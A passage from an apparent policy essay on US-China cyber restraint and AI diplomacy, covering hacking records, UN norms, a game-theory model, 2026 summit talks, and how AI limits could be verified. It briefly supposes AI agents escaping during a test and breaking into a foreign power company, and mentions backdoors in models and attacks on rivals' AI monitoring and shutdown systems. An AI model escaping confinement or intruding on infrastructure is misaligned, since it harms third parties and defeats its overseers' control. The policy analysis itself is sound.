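Data drawn largely from one company's own customers can't separate these causes. FireEye concluded that the agreement was only one of many changes that had been under way for years.

Some of the hacking continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. In April and May 2016, three of them broke into four firms that made computer chips or chemicals used in chipmaking, though FireEye did not see them take any data. Another group collected files on navigation software, which has both military and commercial uses. FireEye noted that investigators can't classify such a theft unless they know who ends up using the data.

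By 2018 the agreement was failing. That November Rob Joyce, then at the NSA, said China had gone well beyond the agreement's bounds. In December the United States charged two Chinese men with working with the Ministry of State Security to break into companies that manage other firms' computers, which gave the hackers access to those firms' data. China denied the accusation.

The trade war, which had also begun in 2018, gave China less reason to refrain from hacking American companies, because American tariffs applied whether or not it hacked them. In 2015 the United States had threatened sanctions specifically over hacking, and China could avoid them by agreeing to stop.

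### What the UN's norms cover

Two months before the Obama-Xi agreement, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had agreed at the United Nations on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. The General Assembly then called on all members to follow them.

Two of the norms matter most for AI. The first is that states should not, in breach of international law, intentionally damage critical infrastructure or stop it from serving the public. The second is that they should take reasonable steps to protect the supply chain for computer products and try to prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions".

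Planting a backdoor in a widely used AI model would go against the second norm, because a backdoor is a harmful hidden function. The first norm would probably protect a data centre that runs hospital systems, but it may not protect one used only to train new models, because each state decides for itself which of its infrastructure is critical. Pre-positioning is another gap, because a group like Volt Typhoon does no damage while it waits inside a power company's network.

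A state that steals a rival's AI model for national security breaks neither the UN norms, which do not prohibit espionage, nor the Obama-Xi agreement.

A later group of UN experts failed to agree on a report in 2017, partly because its members disagreed about how international law applies to cyber operations. In July 2025 the UN's members agreed to set up a permanent forum on cyber security, called the Global Mechanism, which was due to start work in 2026. It decides by consensus, so any member can block a conclusion. The forum can clarify what the norms mean and help poorer countries defend themselves, but it has no investigators to establish who has broken the norms.

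### When does restraint pay?

Nobody can enforce an agreement between rival states, so each state has to find it worth keeping. Game theorists study this problem with a repeated game, in which two players face the same choice round after round. Suppose each state scores 3 in a round if both hold back and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker scores 5 and the victim 0.

In a single round, attacking is always better. Over many rounds, each state can discourage the other from attacking by holding back until it detects an attack, then attacking in every later round.

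Let δ be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with the present one, and *d* the chance that its rival detects cheating. Cheating gains the state 5 − 3 = 2 now. If the rival detects it, the state scores 1 instead of 3 in every later round. Those losses are worth 2 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) today, or 2 × δ ÷ (1 − δ). Restraint therefore holds if

δ × *d* ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (3 − 1) = 1

The table shows how large δ must be. The last column uses a value of 13 instead of 5 for cheating alone, since stealing a frontier model might be worth far more than an ordinary theft.

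| Chance that the rival detects cheating | Cheating alone scores 5 | Cheating alone scores 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 0.96 |

A state's δ is lower if it expects the race to end soon, because δ includes the chance that there will be a next round. A winner would have no reason to fear retaliation. Suppose a government values next year at 95% of this year, but thinks there is a 20% chance each year that somebody will win the AI race for good. Its δ is then 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and if cheating alone scores 5, restraint requires at least a 32% chance of detection. If the government thinks the race has a 50% chance of ending each year, its δ is only 0.475, and restraint fails even if detection is certain. The belief that superintelligence is close can therefore undermine an agreement even if it is false.

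More frequent checks would help against distillation or a long sabotage campaign, but not against a single theft of weights. In the 50% case, checking every three months instead of every year would raise δ per round to 0.83, and a 21% chance of detection each quarter would be enough.

The game also gives both sides the same payoffs, but a laggard has more to steal than a leader, so it suffers less if both attack. If the laggard scores 2 instead of 1 when both attack, the right-hand side of the condition doubles, and with a 20% chance of detection the laggard needs a δ of at least 0.91.

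Mistaken accusations could also end an agreement. If there is a 10% chance each year that one side wrongly blames the other for an attack, an agreement that ends at the first accusation has only a 35% chance of lasting ten years. Governments could respond more mildly, for example by suspending talks for a few months, but that would also reduce the penalty for real cheating.

### What Washington and Beijing have asked for

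In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, along with a plan for countries to cooperate on developing and regulating AI. Two months later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected global governance of AI by international bodies.

Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) describes a trade deal covering fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and Chinese retaliation against American chipmakers. China's account also listed AI among possible areas of cooperation.

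AI became more prominent in 2026, when the two presidents met three times. In Beijing in May they agreed to build a "constructive" relationship "of strategic stability". A Chinese academic commentary (Fudan University, 2026) said the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the governments. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) reports that the White House claimed agreement at the meeting on Iran's and North Korea's nuclear weapons, but Chinese statements did not confirm this.

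Officials discussed AI again at economic talks in September, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on creating a channel for AI incidents. Xi then visited Washington and told Trump that the countries could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse, according to the Chinese account described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

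At the summit, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up the incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still called it AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but describes no major breakthrough at the summit. China later called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

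Bessent said on November 10 that the United States wanted to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, keep human judgment in command, and prevent misunderstandings, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump, however, had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

The same difference appeared in Shenzhen on November 19, when Xi called for joint work on AI's security risks and Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Stan's *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (2026) reported that Xi had also promoted cooperation on AI before the meeting. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that the dispute over AI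 chips and export controls remained unresolved. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected new American chip restrictions to test the improvement in relations.

Bessent said the next day that both presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would go further than a 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent's account is one American official's description of a private conversation, and the governments' accounts of the Beijing summit are a reason to treat it with caution.

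Unofficial talks have gone into more detail. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held talks on AI and security since 2019. In July 2025 Chinese and Western scientists met in Shanghai and asked governments to set limits, verifiable by outsiders, on dangerous AI behaviour. Experts at Brookings also discussed practical steps for the new official dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Participants can explore ideas that officials would avoid, but they can't commit their governments to anything.

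In the September agreement on AI, the two countries promise only talks and a communication channel. Neither promises to stop stealing, copying or sabotaging the other's models.

### Which promises could the other side check?

Proposals for agreements differ in what outsiders can observe and in how much a state would gain by cheating.

| Proposal | What the other side can check | What it can't check | Gain from cheating |
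|---|---|---|---|
| A hotline and incident notices | Whether anyone answers | Incidents that a state conceals | Small |
| Replacing old encryption in parallel | What public websites use | Military and internal networks | Small |
| Joint action against criminals | Arrests and seized servers | Whether officials protect useful hackers | Moderate |
| Leaving AI safety systems alone | Intrusions that it discovers | Intrusions that it misses | Usually small |
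| Leaving nuclear command systems alone | Intrusions that it discovers | Intrusions that it misses | Large in a war |
| Limits on AI development | Large data centres and chip supplies | Better methods and hidden sites | Very large |

An incident channel is useful mainly for accidents. Suppose an American developer's AI agents escape during a test and break into a Chinese power company. Without a prompt explanation, Beijing could easily mistake this for an attack. In the earlier example, a government was deciding whether to strike a rival's AI project, and striking was the best choice if it thought an alarming report had a 45% chance of being right. A convincing explanation that lowered that chance to 20% would make waiting the best choice.

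A hotline works only if somebody answers it, and China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Berkowitz reported that it was unclear which AI incidents would be serious enough to justify using the new channel. By mid-November neither government had publicly explained who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments could at least test the channel every month, as the United States and the Soviet Union regularly tested theirs.

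The switch to post-quantum cryptography needs little enforcement because each country benefits from protecting itself. A shared timetable might still reassure both countries that neither will be exposed for years after the other has finished. It would be awkward for the United States to warn China about the undisclosed weaknesses that American companies found in today's encryption, because the warning could also help Chinese intelligence exploit them.

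Both governments also want to stop criminals from using AI tools, and they have a precedent for cooperation. Chinese police reportedly arrested several hackers at Washington's request shortly before the 2015 summit. But criminal hackers sometimes also work for the state, and a government may be slow to arrest someone whose skills it expects to need. FireEye found that the Chinese groups it followed included contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals as well as officials.

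A promise to leave AI safety systems alone would cover the software that monitors a rival's models, confines them and shuts them down. Either country could suffer if the other lost control of a powerful AI. If that danger reduced the value to a state of cheating while its rival kept the promise from 5 to 2, the state would do better by holding back even in a single round, and the promise would need no verification. The promise would be less secure if a government thought the damage would stay in its rival's country, or if it was desperate to stop the rival's project.

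Nuclear command systems are more dangerous to leave out of an agreement. *Deterring or Spiralling?* (Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto, 2025), a report from a Dutch research centre, warns that interfering with early-warning or command systems could lead to serious miscalculation and escalation. A state that finds an intruder there may suspect that its rival is preparing a nuclear first strike. The report sees enough shared concern between Europe and China to begin work on reducing such risks, and suggests that European states could start by limiting their own use of AI in decisions about force. The danger of a mistaken war gives both sides good reason to stay out of these systems in peacetime, but a state at war might think that disabling them could save it, and a peacetime promise would probably do little to stop it.

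### How inspections could work

Limits on AI development would need inspections. If the United States and China agreed to cap the computing used to train any model, each could look for the other's large data centres with satellites and monitor their electricity use. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, so a register could record where each one went.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally record a short code calculated from the weights they were training. The developer would keep records of its training runs. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read their codes, and ask the developer to show which declared run had produced them.

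Sampling works well against large violations. If a developer with 100,000 chips secretly used 10,000 of them for a forbidden run, a random check of 30 chips would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If it used only 1,000, the chance would be 26%, and inspectors would have to check about 300 chips to reach 95%. Sampling would not find chips in an undeclared warehouse. A limit on computing also becomes less effective as better methods get more capability out of each chip.

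The inspections could reveal secrets. To confirm that a code came from a declared run, somebody has to repeat part of the training, which requires the weights, the data and the method. Even an inspector who only walked through the building could learn about its security, power supply and cooling. In terms of the earlier inequality, inspections raise the chance of catching a cheat, but they also raise *p*, the chance that an attack succeeds. They would also be hard to reconcile with SL5's strict limits on access.

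Nuclear arms control had a similar problem, because inspectors had to check warheads without learning their design. From 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and international experts worked on devices that would measure a warhead's radiation but show an inspector only whether it matched the declaration. An AI version might be a sealed computer, examined by both countries, that would rerun part of a model's training, report whether the result matched what the developer had declared, and then erase everything. Each country would have to be confident that the other had not hidden a backdoor in the machine, and developers would have to trust that nobody could steal their models' weights from it.

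### The case against AI arms control

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that the United States should not attempt this kind of agreement. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

They think China would sign a treaty intending to cheat, while American law would make American companies obey it. China is also behind in AI models and chips, so it would gain from a treaty that slowed everybody else. They consider verification nearly impossible because the same model can draft a legal document or a fraudulent email, which leaves nothing for an inspector to count. The article discloses that an AI model, Claude, largely wrote the part containing the verification argument.

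Dodge and Hochberg also cite Germany, which broke the Treaty of Versailles without serious consequences, and the Soviet Union, which had a poor record of complying with arms control. They add that treaties limited what the United States could learn about the restricted weapons, while a country that cheated kept learning. They would rather the United States develop AI as fast as possible and deny China chips, cloud computing, software and expertise.

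The repeated game makes their point about cheating precise. Suppose both countries have a δ of 0.76, and American cheating has a 60% chance of becoming known, because of journalists, courts and Congress, while Chinese cheating has a 20% chance. The left-hand side of the condition is then 1.9 for the United States and 0.63 for China, so the United States would keep the agreement and China would break it.

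If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that racing is against even the winner's interests, China could have its own reasons to keep a treaty. If Abiri is right that AI leads do not last, a treaty that slowed both countries would hurt the United States less than Dodge and Hochberg fear. But even if both arguments are right, a rival could still sign a treaty and cheat in secret.

The historical record is also more mixed than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each sent inspectors to the other's bases. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile. The treaty removed a class of weapons from Europe for many years before it failed, though missiles are much easier to count than AI training runs.

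Dodge and Hochberg's alternative, denying China advanced chips, requires some of the same information as a treaty. The United States has to know where the chips go, and Dodge and Hochberg describe smuggling and the use of restricted chips through cloud services. Better tracking would help enforce either policy. They could fairly answer that an embargo still raises China's costs even if some chips get through, whereas a treaty that only one side obeys puts that side at a disadvantage.

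The case against agreements with China is strongest for limits on AI development, where a country could gain the most by cheating and inspectors would have the most trouble detecting it. The case is much weaker against a channel for communicating about incidents, which would not slow American developers and would do the United States little harm if China ignored it. A ban on stealing model weights is more like a limit on development, because China could gain a great deal from one undetected theft. If the United States signed such a ban, it would still need to protect its models as though China had not signed.
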